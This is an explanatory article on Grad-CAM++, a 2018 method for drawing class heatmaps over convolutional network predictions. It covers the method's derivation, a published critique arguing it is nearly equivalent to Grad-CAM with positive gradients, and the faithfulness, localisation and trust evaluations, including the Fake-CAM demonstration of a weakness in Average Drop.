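# Grad-CAM++: the 2018 method for visual explanations of convolutional networks

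## Class activation heatmaps and the faults Grad-CAM++ was meant to fix

Grad-CAM++ is a method for explaining an image classifier's output for a particular image. It takes an image and a class, such as "dog", and produces a heatmap that gives higher scores to the image regions that contributed more to the classifier's score for that class. The method applies to convolutional neural networks, the type of network that dominated image recognition in the 2010s. Aditya Chattopadhyay, Anirban Sarkar, Prantik Howlader and Vineeth N Balasubramanian presented it in 2018 as an improvement on an earlier method, Grad-CAM, especially for images with several objects of the same class.

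People want such heatmaps because a classifier outputs a label without a reason. A network that recognises boats by the water around them will do well on boats afloat but fail on a boat on a trailer, and a heatmap might reveal the problem beforehand. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted explanations to help researchers find failures in weak systems, and to help users decide how much to trust predictions from systems about as good as people.

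Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) posted *Grad-CAM++* on the preprint server arXiv in October 2017. The conference version, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018), is on pages 839 to 847 of the proceedings of WACV, the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision. In November 2018 they replaced the preprint with a longer version and changed "Generalized" in the title to "Improved". The longer version adds experiments on image captioning, action recognition in video, and knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one. On their project page, they list the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad as their institution and credit the first three authors with equal contributions. Their co-author Balasubramanian was an assistant professor there until March 2018.

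Programmers can use existing implementations of Grad-CAM++. Gildenblat (2021), in *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, lists it among nine heatmap methods in pytorch-grad-cam, a library for the neural-network framework PyTorch. The library's PyPI download page, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, recommends the library for diagnosing predictions both during development and in production. Anaconda's package page, *grad-cam*, names Grad-CAM++ in its short description and gives 7 April 2025 as the date of the last update. HyperAI, a catalogue of papers and code, links the paper to more than a dozen code repositories, including the toolkits TorchCAM and tf-explain, though a linked toolkit does not necessarily implement the method. Balasubramanian's 2026 *Curriculum Vitae* reports 13,833 citations for all 222 of his peer-reviewed publications combined, which gives only an upper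 limit for Grad-CAM++.

### From pixels to a class score

An image enters a convolutional network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer contains a set of filters, each of them a small block of numbers that the network acquired in training. The network slides a filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum comes out large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Then a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns every negative sum into zero and leaves the positive ones alone:

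$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

The grid of activations that one filter produces in this way for an image is a feature map.

Later layers repeat the operation on the previous layer's feature maps, so their filters respond to combinations of simpler patterns. The network also shrinks the grids between some layers. In VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has become 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 positions by the last convolutional layer. An early filter might respond to an edge, while one of these late filters might respond to an ear or a wheel, and its feature map records roughly where that feature is in the image.

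VGG-16 then passes all these activations through fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, so the spatial grid is lost. The last of these layers outputs one number per class, the class score, written $Y^c$ for class $c$. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Heatmap methods usually start from the last convolutional layer because it is the last to keep the grid. Earlier layers keep it too but respond to simpler patterns, so Selvaraju and colleagues expected the last convolutional layer to offer the best compromise between meaning and position.

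One more quantity is necessary. Let $A^k_{ij}$ stand for the activation at row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$. The gradient of the class score with respect to that activation,

$$\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

is the rate at which the score would rise if this one activation rose slightly and all the others in its layer stayed put. With a gradient of 0.5, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train networks, yields the gradients for all positions of all feature maps in a single backward sweep. They hold only for small changes. A gradient does not tell anyone what would happen to the score if the ear vanished from the picture altogether.

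### CAM: reading the weights off the last layer

The simplest way to get a heatmap is to build a network in which no fully connected layers stand between the feature maps and the final layer of class weights. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, did this and called the result class activation mapping, or CAM. Their networks boil each feature map down to a single number by global average pooling, that is, by averaging over all its positions. The final layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight $w^c_k$, which training has set for that feature map and that class, and adds up the results. If one leaves out the division by the number of positions, which only changes the scale, the class score is

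$$Y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

Since this is nothing but addition and multiplication, the order of the sums can change:

$$Y^c = \sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \Big).$$

The bracket holds one number per position, and these numbers add up exactly to the class score. They form the CAM heatmap, $L^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$. Enlarged to the size of the image, the heatmap shows how much each region contributed. The factor $w^c_k$ is the map weight, a single number that multiplies a whole feature map. The CAM family consists of all methods that build a heatmap from a weighted sum of feature maps, including Grad-CAM++. These methods differ mainly in how they get the map weights.

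The heatmaps vary with the class. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the heatmap for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the one for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues give two limits of CAM as their reason for looking for another method. CAM works only on networks that end in the pooling layer described above, and any other network needs new linear classifiers, one for each class, trained on top of its feature maps. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to modify three well-known networks. They replaced the fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer, the pooling layer and a new final layer, then trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million images from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. These changes reduced accuracy. The share of validation images on which the network's first guess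 was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, although adding two more convolutional layers to AlexNet recovered most of the loss. Another problem is that the heatmap explains the altered network rather than the original.

### Grad-CAM: averaging the gradients

Grad-CAM leaves the network as it is and computes the map weights from gradients. For a chosen class, Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the class score (before softmax) at every position of a feature map, and average:

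$$w^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in the map, 196 for a grid of 14 by 14. The heatmap is again a weighted sum of feature maps, this time with a ReLU around it:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \Big)$$

As a simple example of the arithmetic, suppose the last convolutional layer has only two feature maps, each with four positions. The first responds to dogs' ears and has an activation of 3 at the top left and zeros elsewhere. The second responds to wheels and has an activation of 2 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere. For the class "dog", let the gradients be 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 on the ear map and −0.2 throughout the wheel map. Averaging the gradients gives map weights of 0.5 and −0.2. The weighted sum of the maps is 1.5 at the top left and −0.4 at the bottom right, and the ReLU sets the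 negative value to zero. The resulting heatmap is bright only at the top left, where the ear is.

Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted only regions that support the class, and negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. They found that without it, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well.

On a CAM network, Grad-CAM and CAM give each map the same weight. In the formula for $Y^c$ above, the gradient with respect to any activation in map $k$ is $w^c_k$ at every position, so the average gradient is also $w^c_k$. Grad-CAM also works on networks that CAM can't handle, including those that write captions or answer questions about pictures. When fully connected layers follow the feature maps, however, the gradients generally differ from position to position, as they did on the ear map, and the heatmap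 scores may no longer add up to the class score. Grad-CAM's averaging discards the differences between gradients, and Grad-CAM++ changes this step.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, far fewer than the older method of covering patches of the image and reclassifying it each time. Selvaraju and colleagues also tested localisation, meaning how well a heatmap covers the object that people have marked in the image, by drawing a box around the largest bright area of each heatmap. For the top prediction, Grad-CAM on an unaltered VGG-16 failed on 56.51% of ImageNet's validation images, and CAM on a retrained one failed on 57.20%. When any of the top five predictions could count, CAM did slightly better, failing on 45.14% against Grad-CAM's 46.41%.

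Heatmaps are coarse, so for display a program enlarges them to the size of the image and lays them over it in colour. For their experiments, Chattopadhyay and colleagues also multiply the image, pixel by pixel, by its enlarged heatmap. This produces an explanation map, in which high-scoring regions keep their brightness and the rest goes dark. Their project page shows examples made with the networks AlexNet and ResNet.

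### Missed objects and partial coverage

Chattopadhyay and colleagues found two faults in Grad-CAM's heatmaps. When an image contains several objects of one class, the heatmap may miss some of them. When there is only one object, the heatmap often covers just parts of it. They illustrated these faults by comparing Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ heatmaps on example images. In pictures of several dogs, Grad-CAM++ covers all the dogs more fully than Grad-CAM does. Grad-CAM also leaves out part of a snake and part of a bird, while Grad-CAM++ covers the snake's full length and includes the bird's head and legs. A few selected pictures can show that the faults occur, but the paper's measurements are needed to judge how often.

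The missed objects had drawn little attention before, perhaps because a heatmap could pass the tests in the Grad-CAM paper without covering every object. The paper's localisation test keeps only the largest connected bright area of a heatmap, so a heatmap that highlights one dog out of three can pass. The paper also used the Pointing Game, a test devised by other researchers, in which a heatmap scores a hit if its single brightest point lies on any marked object of the class, so highlighting one dog is enough there too.

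In the earlier Grad-CAM localisation test, VGG-16's top prediction was wrong on 30.38% of the images, and a wrong label counted as a failure. The remaining failures, about 26% of all images, had the right label but a box from the Grad-CAM heatmap that was not accurate enough. Some of those boxes were presumably too small because the heatmap covered only part of the object, but others may have been too large or in the wrong place, and the published figure does not separate these errors.

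Whether partial coverage is a fault depends on what a heatmap is for. A heatmap that shows half a snake fails at localisation, but it may still be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network used for its prediction, because the network may have needed only that half. Zhou and colleagues reported heatmaps that highlighted the head of a hen and the plates of a barbell, and took this as a sign that the method worked, since those parts distinguished the class from others. They also argued that average pooling trains a network to respond to every distinctive part of an object, because each low activation reduces the average, while max pooling trains it to respond only to the strongest part. A patchy heatmap can therefore result from the network as well as from the heatmap method.

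The missed dogs are a stronger complaint, though not a conclusive one. If a network's score for "dog" draws on three similar dogs, a heatmap that shows only one of them is misleading by either standard. But one clear dog may be enough for a high score, and a viewer can't tell from the picture whether the score drew on one dog or all three.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues attributed both faults to the way Grad-CAM computes the weight of each feature map. It takes a plain average of the gradients, which counts every position equally, whether or not the filter detected anything there. Grad-CAM++ instead gives each gradient its own coefficient.

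## How Grad-CAM++ weights the feature maps, and whether the derivation holds

Chattopadhyay and colleagues make their case with a toy example of three feature maps, each with 80 pixels. The filters respond to patterns of different sizes, so 15 pixels are active in the first map, 4 in the second and 2 in the third. The activation and gradient are both 1 at every active pixel and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all 80 pixels, which gives map weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The largest patch in the heatmap is then 7.5 times as bright as the smallest, although the class score is equally sensitive to every active pixel. As a result, a small dog next to a large one could be hard to see in the heatmap.

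Grad-CAM++ multiplies each gradient by its own coefficient, $\alpha$, before summing them. In the toy case, the ideal coefficient for an active pixel is one divided by the number of active pixels in its map, which gives 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 for the three maps. The scaled gradients in each map then add up to 1, so all three maps get the same weight and the three patches are equally bright.

The example relies on gradients that are zero wherever the map is inactive, and in some networks this never happens. A ResNet has the same kind of final layers as a CAM network, so the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map, whether or not the filter responded there. Grad-CAM's average then doesn't depend on the size of the patch. The fading can occur only in networks such as VGG-16, which have more layers between the feature maps and the output scores, and only to the extent that the positive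 gradients are concentrated at the active positions.

### Deriving the coefficients

Real feature maps are not made of ones and zeros, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues needed a general formula for $\alpha$. They define the map weight as

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^{kc}_{ij}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right).$$

The coefficients take the place of the common factor $1/Z$ in Grad-CAM's average, and the ReLU replaces every negative gradient with zero.

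To find the coefficients, they borrow CAM's equation for the class score. Let $T^k$ stand for the total activation of map $k$, that is, the sum of $A^k_{ab}$ over all positions. They insert their definition of the map weight, leave out the ReLU for the time being, and get

$$Y^c = \sum_k \Big( \sum_{a,b} \alpha^{kc}_{ab}\, \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ab}} \Big)\, T^k.$$

Next they differentiate both sides with respect to a single activation, $A^k_{ij}$:

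$$\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \sum_{a,b} \alpha^{kc}_{ab}\, \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ab}} + T^k \alpha^{kc}_{ij}\, \frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}.$$

The first term on the right appears because $T^k$ grows by one unit for each unit of $A^k_{ij}$, and the second because the gradient itself may change. They differentiate once more with respect to the same activation:

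$$\frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} = 2\,\alpha^{kc}_{ij}\, \frac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + T^k \alpha^{kc}_{ij}\, \frac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}.$$

Now only one coefficient is left, and they solve for it:

$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + T^k\, \dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}.$$

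Second and third derivatives are expensive to compute in a large network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid the expense by choosing a convenient form for $Y^c$. They write $S^c$ for the network's output for the class before softmax, and let $Y^c$ be its exponential, $Y^c = \exp(S^c)$. They also use the fact that a network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear: as long as a small change in an activation switches no ReLU on or off, $S^c$ changes in a straight line, and its second and third derivatives are zero. If $g$ is the gradient of $S^c$ at the position in question, the first three derivatives of $Y^c$ are $e^{S}g$, $e^{S}g^2$ and $e^{S}g^3$. The factor $e^{S}$ cancels, which leaves

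$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + T^k g^3} = \frac{1}{2 + g\,T^k}.$$

Where $g$ is zero, the middle expression is undefined and programmers set the coefficient to zero.

The "higher-order" terms are powers of the ordinary gradient, which Grad-CAM already computes, so Grad-CAM++ also needs only one backward pass. The network has no curvature between the points where its ReLUs switch, so all the curvature comes from the exponential. If $Y^c$ were equal to $S^c$, the numerator and denominator of the general formula would both be zero.

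The formula has roughly the form the toy case requires. With a gradient of 1, an active pixel in a map with $n$ active pixels gets a coefficient of $1/(2+n)$, where the ideal was $1/n$. Maps with more total activation get smaller coefficients, which equalises the maps more strongly when $g\,T^k$ is large compared with 2.

### Lerma and Lucas's objections

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, disputed nearly every step of this derivation. They first note that each class has only one equation but a separate coefficient for every position of every feature map, or 100,352 coefficients in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Infinitely many sets of coefficients satisfy the equation, so algebra can't single out one set without further conditions.

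Differentiating seems to supply those conditions only because Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat the coefficients as constants. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ for $\alpha$ by differentiating both sides. Treating $\alpha$ as a constant gives $\alpha = 2x$, but the right answer is $\alpha = x$. Requiring the original equation to hold for all nearby activations, as well as for the image at hand, would add equations. But the coefficients would then have to stay the same when the activations change, and the finished formula for the coefficients contains the total activation $T^k$.

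Even with constant coefficients, the first derivative is wrong. Changing one activation can change the gradients at all other positions in every map, so the correct equation contains a cross-derivative for each of those positions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept only the term for the position itself. With an exponential score, the omitted terms are not negligible in general. The cross-derivative for two positions is $e^{S}$ times the product of their gradients, and there's no reason for it to be smaller than the $e^{S}g^2$ that they kept.

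The exponential is arbitrary too. Chattopadhyay and colleagues justify it on the ground that $Y^c$ may be any smooth, increasing function of $S^c$. Lerma and Lucas point out that $\exp(\lambda S^c)$ is just as smooth for any positive number $\lambda$, and yields

$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \lambda\, g\,T^k}.$$

A large $\lambda$ would push the map weights towards the equal weights of the toy case, and a small one would leave the coefficients close to one half. The choice of $\lambda = 1$ therefore determines how much the method corrects for patch size, but the derivation does not justify it. They also note that adding any linear function of the activations to $Y^c$ leaves the second and third derivatives, and therefore the coefficients, unchanged, even though the same coefficients cannot satisfy both the old equation and the new one.

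A simple example, which is not in either paper, confirms that the formula does not satisfy the equation it starts from. Take a network with one feature map that has a single position, an activation of 2 and a gradient of 1, so that $S^c = 2$ and $Y^c = e^2$. The formula gives a coefficient of $1/(2+2)$, or 1/4, and a map weight of $e^2/4$. Multiplying that weight by the activation gives $e^2/2$, but the starting equation requires the result to equal $Y^c$, which is twice as large. The coefficient that satisfies the equation is 1/2.

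The derivation therefore does not establish the formula. One can still defend the formula as a rule of thumb that reduces the weight of maps with large patches, and judge it by its results. Lerma and Lucas accept that Grad-CAM++ usually does better than Grad-CAM in published comparisons, and think the idea of a separate coefficient for each position might be worth saving with a better formula. They then asked how much the coefficients contribute to the better results.

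### The coefficients in a real network

For a sample image on VGG-16, Lerma and Lucas found that most values of $g\,T^k$ in the last convolutional layer lay between −0.2 and 0.15. These values are small compared with the 2 in the denominator, so the coefficients stay close to one half. Lerma and Lucas put them at about 0.48 to 0.53 (the ends of the interval would give 0.56 and 0.47). They saw the same pattern on every image they tried. They then plotted the coefficients for 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set with the same thousand classes as ImageNet, and most were again close to one half.

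If every coefficient is one half, it has no effect on the finished heatmap, since programs rescale heatmaps to run from 0 to 1. What remains is the average of the positive gradients. Lerma and Lucas call this simpler method Grad-CAM+, and write its map weight as

$$w^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right).$$

They found it in some existing programs called Grad-CAM, so a published comparison with "Grad-CAM" may depend on whose code the researchers ran.

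Neither paper applies the finished formula to the toy case, but the arithmetic is short. A map with $n$ active pixels, each with an activation of 1 and a gradient of $g$, has a map weight of $ng/(2+ng)$. With $g = 1$, as in the original example, the weights are 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, much closer together than Grad-CAM's. However, this makes $g\,T^k$ 15 for the largest map, a hundred times the upper end of the range that Lerma and Lucas reported. With $g = 0.01$, it is 0.15, which is at the upper end of that range, and the weights are 0.070, 0.020 and 0.010. The table divides each weight by that of the smallest map.

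| Method | 15 active pixels | 4 active pixels | 2 active pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 7.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| The authors' ideal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ with $g = 1$ | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ with $g = 0.01$ | 7.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

With realistic gradients for VGG-16, the formula leaves nearly all of the imbalance it was meant to remove. It would correct more of the imbalance in a network with larger gradients or activations.

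A few coefficients were far from one half. On the sample image they reached −83.78 and 42.94, and over the 10,000 images the extremes were about −1.4 million and 560,000. Lerma and Lucas see no justification for such values and take them as a sign that the formula is numerically unstable, because its denominator is close to zero when $g\,T^k$ is near −2. In a ReLU network, this instability probably doesn't harm the heatmaps. Activations there are never negative, so $g\,T^k$ can only be near −2 if $g$ is negative, and in that case the ReLU in the map weight multiplies the coefficient by zero. Where $g$ is positive, the coefficient always lies between 0 and one half. In layers whose activations can be negative, the coefficient can be huge even where $g$ is positive, so the instability can affect the heatmap.

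The problem may also return when programmers alter the formula. In the torchcam toolkit's code, the denominator includes a sum over all positions, in which each activation is multiplied by the cubed gradient at its own position. The published formula instead multiplies the cubed gradient at one position by the total activation. The two agree if all the gradients in a map are equal. If the gradients differ, the sum can be negative even for a position with a positive gradient, and the ReLU then doesn't prevent the problem.

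### What dropping negative gradients contributes

To test whether Grad-CAM+ does as well as Grad-CAM++, Lerma and Lucas gave the network explanation maps, which are copies of the images with the low-scoring regions darkened. They used the 4,219 ImageNetV2 images for which the network had given the right class a probability above 0.5. For each image, they divided the network's confidence with the first method's map by its confidence with the second's, and they took the geometric mean of these ratios. A mean above 1 favours the method named first.

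| Comparison | Gradients taken before softmax | Gradients taken after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

On a logarithmic scale, where such ratios add up, dropping the negative gradients accounts for about 70% of the advantage of Grad-CAM++ when the gradients come from before softmax, and for over 90% when they come from after it. The published formula uses gradients from before softmax, where the coefficients add 6%. This effect is small, but too consistent over 4,219 images to be chance.

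On individual images, the two methods also differ more than the word "equivalent" in the paper's title suggests. One standard deviation in the comparison between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+ is a factor of about 1.5 in the network's confidence with gradients from before softmax, and about 1.1 with gradients from after softmax. One likely reason is that the plots of the coefficients count every position equally. The maps that dominate a heatmap tend to have large gradients and activations, and their coefficients are the most likely to fall well below one half. After softmax, the gradients are usually smaller, because the probability of a class changes little once the network is confident, and the coefficients are closer to constant. Lerma and Lucas leave other networks and datasets to future work.

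Chattopadhyay and colleagues had already tested Grad-CAM++ without the ReLU on the gradients. With negative gradients allowed, its explanation maps preserved more of the network's confidence than Grad-CAM's on only 26% of the images. Lerma and Lucas cite this experiment to support their view that the positive gradients account for the method's results. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM++ needs the ReLU, but not that negative gradients are harmful in general, because Grad-CAM keeps them and won most of these comparisons. If the coefficients had all been one half, the altered Grad-CAM++ would have produced the same heatmaps as Grad-CAM, and neither would have won. The poor result may come from the unstable coefficients, which occur with negative gradients and which the ReLU would otherwise have set to zero. Negative gradients also get slightly larger coefficients than positive ones, which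 lowers all the map weights.

Some later papers, such as *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), still attribute the better localisation of Grad-CAM++ to its higher-order derivatives. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the CAM family, describes the method as a weighted combination of positive partial derivatives, which fits the measurements better.

In Grad-CAM, a feature map with a negative weight, such as the wheel map for the class "dog", darkens the regions where it is active. Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM+ set negative gradients to zero, so no map in a ReLU network can have a negative weight. Some maps that had negative weights in Grad-CAM now get positive ones. For example, if a map has four positions with gradients of 0.3, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, Grad-CAM gives it a weight of −0.15 and Grad-CAM+ gives it 0.075, so the map brightens regions it used to darken.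 Because hundreds of maps add brightness and none remove it, the heatmap tends to spread. A wider heatmap also leaves more of the picture visible in the explanation map, which may by itself raise the network's confidence.

For localisation, the spread can be an advantage. *LID 2020*, a report on a competition in learning from imperfect data, describes how a team from Seoul National University traced the small bright areas of CAM heatmaps partly to negatively weighted activations inside the object. To fix this, the team set negative map weights to zero. In a network that ends in average pooling, this has the same effect as Grad-CAM+, because all the gradients in a map are equal there. In other networks Grad-CAM+ goes further, because a single positive gradient gives a map a positive weight. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) reports that the same remedy generally improved localisation for both CAM and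 Grad-CAM on versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with an added output branch.

The experiments in *CAM Back Again* (2024) suggest why. In two newer convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and SLaK, the feature maps with negative weights were active in much the same places as those with positive weights, so subtracting them dims the object itself in the heatmap. Leaving them out makes the heatmap cover the object better, but it also omits part of the calculation that produced the class score, because these maps lower that score.

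## What the authors measured and what the scores show

Since the derivation does not establish the formula, the case for Grad-CAM++ depends on how well its heatmaps do in tests. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested them for faithfulness, localisation and human trust, meaning how much confidence a heatmap gives people in the network. A heatmap can do well on one of these and badly on another. For the network that recognises boats by the water around them, a heatmap that highlights the water is faithful, but it localises the boat badly and ought to lower people's trust.

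Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that better localisation makes a heatmap more faithful and increases trust. The link to faithfulness holds only if the network relies on the whole object.

### Confidence in darkened images

Their test of faithfulness uses explanation maps, in which low-scoring regions are dark. If a heatmap highlights the regions that mattered to the network, the network should stay confident when it sees little else. Let $y_i$ be the network's confidence in its predicted class for image $i$, and $o_i$ its confidence in the same class when it sees the explanation map. The Average Drop over $N$ images is

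$$\frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\; y_i - o_i)}{y_i}.$$

In their example, a network's confidence in "tiger" falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a drop of 50%. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 would also be a 50% drop. A rise counts as a drop of zero.

A separate score, the increase in confidence, is the percentage of images for which confidence rises ($o_i$ is larger than $y_i$). The win rate is the percentage of images on which one method's explanation map causes a smaller fall in confidence than another's. A good method has a low Average Drop and high values on the other two scores.

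Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran the test on the ImageNet validation images and on 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, which often contain objects of several classes. Their main network was VGG-16, and they repeated the test on the older AlexNet and the newer ResNet-50. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Network and images | Average Drop, Grad-CAM | Average Drop, Grad-CAM++ | Increase, Grad-CAM | Increase, Grad-CAM++ | Win rate of Grad-CAM++ |
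|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 46.56 | 36.84 | 13.42 | 17.05 | 70.72 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 28.54 | 19.53 | 21.43 | 18.96 | 61.47 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 82.86 | 62.75 | 3.16 | 8.24 | 86.56 |
| AlexNet, VOC 2007 | 45.82 | 29.16 | 14.38 | 19.76 | 72.79 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30.36 | 28.90 | 22.11 | 22.16 | 60.51 |
| ResNet-50, VOC 2007 | 20.86 | 16.19 | 21.99 | 19.52 | 58.61 |

Grad-CAM++ has the lower Average Drop and the higher win rate in every row. (For VGG-16 on VOC 2007, the two methods' published win rates add up to 100.91%, so at least one is slightly wrong.) Grad-CAM did better on increase in confidence in two of the three VOC tests, those using VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM's narrower heatmaps darken more of the other objects in a VOC picture, which may have been lowering the network's confidence in the class.

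Grad-CAM++'s advantage over Grad-CAM is largest on AlexNet and nearly disappears on ResNet-50, where their Average Drops on ImageNet differ by 1.5 percentage points. This fits the structure of ResNet-50, where the imbalance between large and small patches does not arise. Grad-CAM++ still had the smaller drop on 60.51% of the ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, which suggests that its wins were more frequent but smaller than its losses.

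Chattopadhyay and colleagues also noticed that the Average Drop is lower for more accurate networks, whichever method draws the heatmap. They suggest that it could help researchers develop networks that generalise better. But this pattern means that the score depends on how well a network handles darkened pictures, so researchers can only use it to compare heatmap methods on the same network.

### Which heatmaps people preferred

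For the trust study, Chattopadhyay and colleagues recruited 13 people who knew nothing about deep learning. The study used 250 images, 50 from each of five ImageNet classes that VGG-16 recognises especially well. Participants saw each image with its class and two unlabelled explanation maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from Grad-CAM++. They chose the map they felt best described the object, or answered "same".

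Each image was worth one point, divided according to the 13 answers. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23, which correspond to 1,426, 729 and 1,095 of the 3,250 answers. When participants had a preference, they chose Grad-CAM++ about two times in three. On their poster, Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the study as an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and write that 43.88% of people preferred Grad-CAM++. That figure is a share of answers, and the published totals do not show how many of the 13 people favored Grad-CAM++ overall.

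Participants in the study judged how well a map described the object, so a map showing a whole bird would probably beat one showing only its head, even if the network had used only the head. Chattopadhyay and colleagues link these preferences to trust by assuming that VGG-16 has learnt the classes adequately, so that the map people prefer also increases their trust in the network more. But the study used five classes that the network nearly always gets right, so it could not show whether the maps help people notice when they should distrust the network.

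### Boxes around objects

The localisation test uses VOC 2012, in which people have drawn a box around each object. Chattopadhyay and colleagues rescale the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and keep only the pixels above a threshold $\delta$. Their score is

$$\mathrm{Loc}(\delta) = \frac{\text{kept pixels inside the boxes}}{\text{area of the boxes} + \text{kept pixels outside the boxes}}.$$

This is the usual measure of overlap, intersection over union (IoU). It is 1 if the kept pixels fill the boxes exactly and falls if they miss part of a box or extend outside it. The network was a VGG-16 further trained on VOC 2012, and the test covered images in which at least one of its top five predictions had a box.

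| Threshold $\delta$ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Grad-CAM++'s lead over Grad-CAM grows from 3% to 75% as the threshold rises. Grad-CAM's heatmaps evidently have narrower peaks, so a high threshold leaves less of the object covered. This supports the complaint about partial coverage, but the size of the lead depends on the threshold. When each method uses its best of the three thresholds, Grad-CAM++ scores 0.38 and Grad-CAM scores 0.33, a lead of 15%.

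No table gives separate scores for images with several objects of one class, although these were the main reason for the new method. The VOC score falls when a heatmap misses one of several dogs, because the area of the boxes includes all of them, but the published averages mix such images with pictures of a single dog. Chattopadhyay and colleagues support their claim about several objects with example pictures. In examples from *Multi-scale discriminative Region Discovery for Weakly-Supervised Object Localization* (2019), however, Grad-CAM++ finds only some of the animals, boats or bicycles, while a rival method finds them all. Both sets of examples come from researchers presenting their own method. One could test the claim by taking the VOC images with two or more boxes of a class and counting how many of the boxes contain a bright region.

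Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared the methods on action recognition in video, where Grad-CAM++ again did better on the confidence scores. For image captions, they show example heatmaps, and those from Grad-CAM++ cover more of what the caption describes.

The authors also used heatmaps in knowledge distillation, training a small network to produce heatmaps similar to those of a larger one. On VOC 2007, this raised the small network's mean average precision, a measure of accuracy, from 0.31 to 0.42. The poster by Chattopadhyay and colleagues gives no Grad-CAM score for that experiment, so the gain may come from using heatmaps of any kind. A second experiment compared both methods, using a 40-layer teacher network and a 16-layer student. Combined with ordinary distillation, Grad-CAM++ heatmaps gave a test error of 5.56%, against 5.8% with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 5.68% with no heatmaps.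 Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

### Fake-CAM and the size of the heatmap

A heatmap can get a low Average Drop by leaving most of the picture bright. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method. For every image and class, its heatmap is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0, so the explanation map is almost identical to the original picture. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM has an Average Drop of 0.15%, far below that of any real method.

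Fake-CAM also raises the network's confidence on 45.51% of the images, more than twice the figure for Grad-CAM++. Hiding a corner presumably changes the confidence only slightly, raising it about as often as lowering it, and the increase score counts every rise equally, however small.

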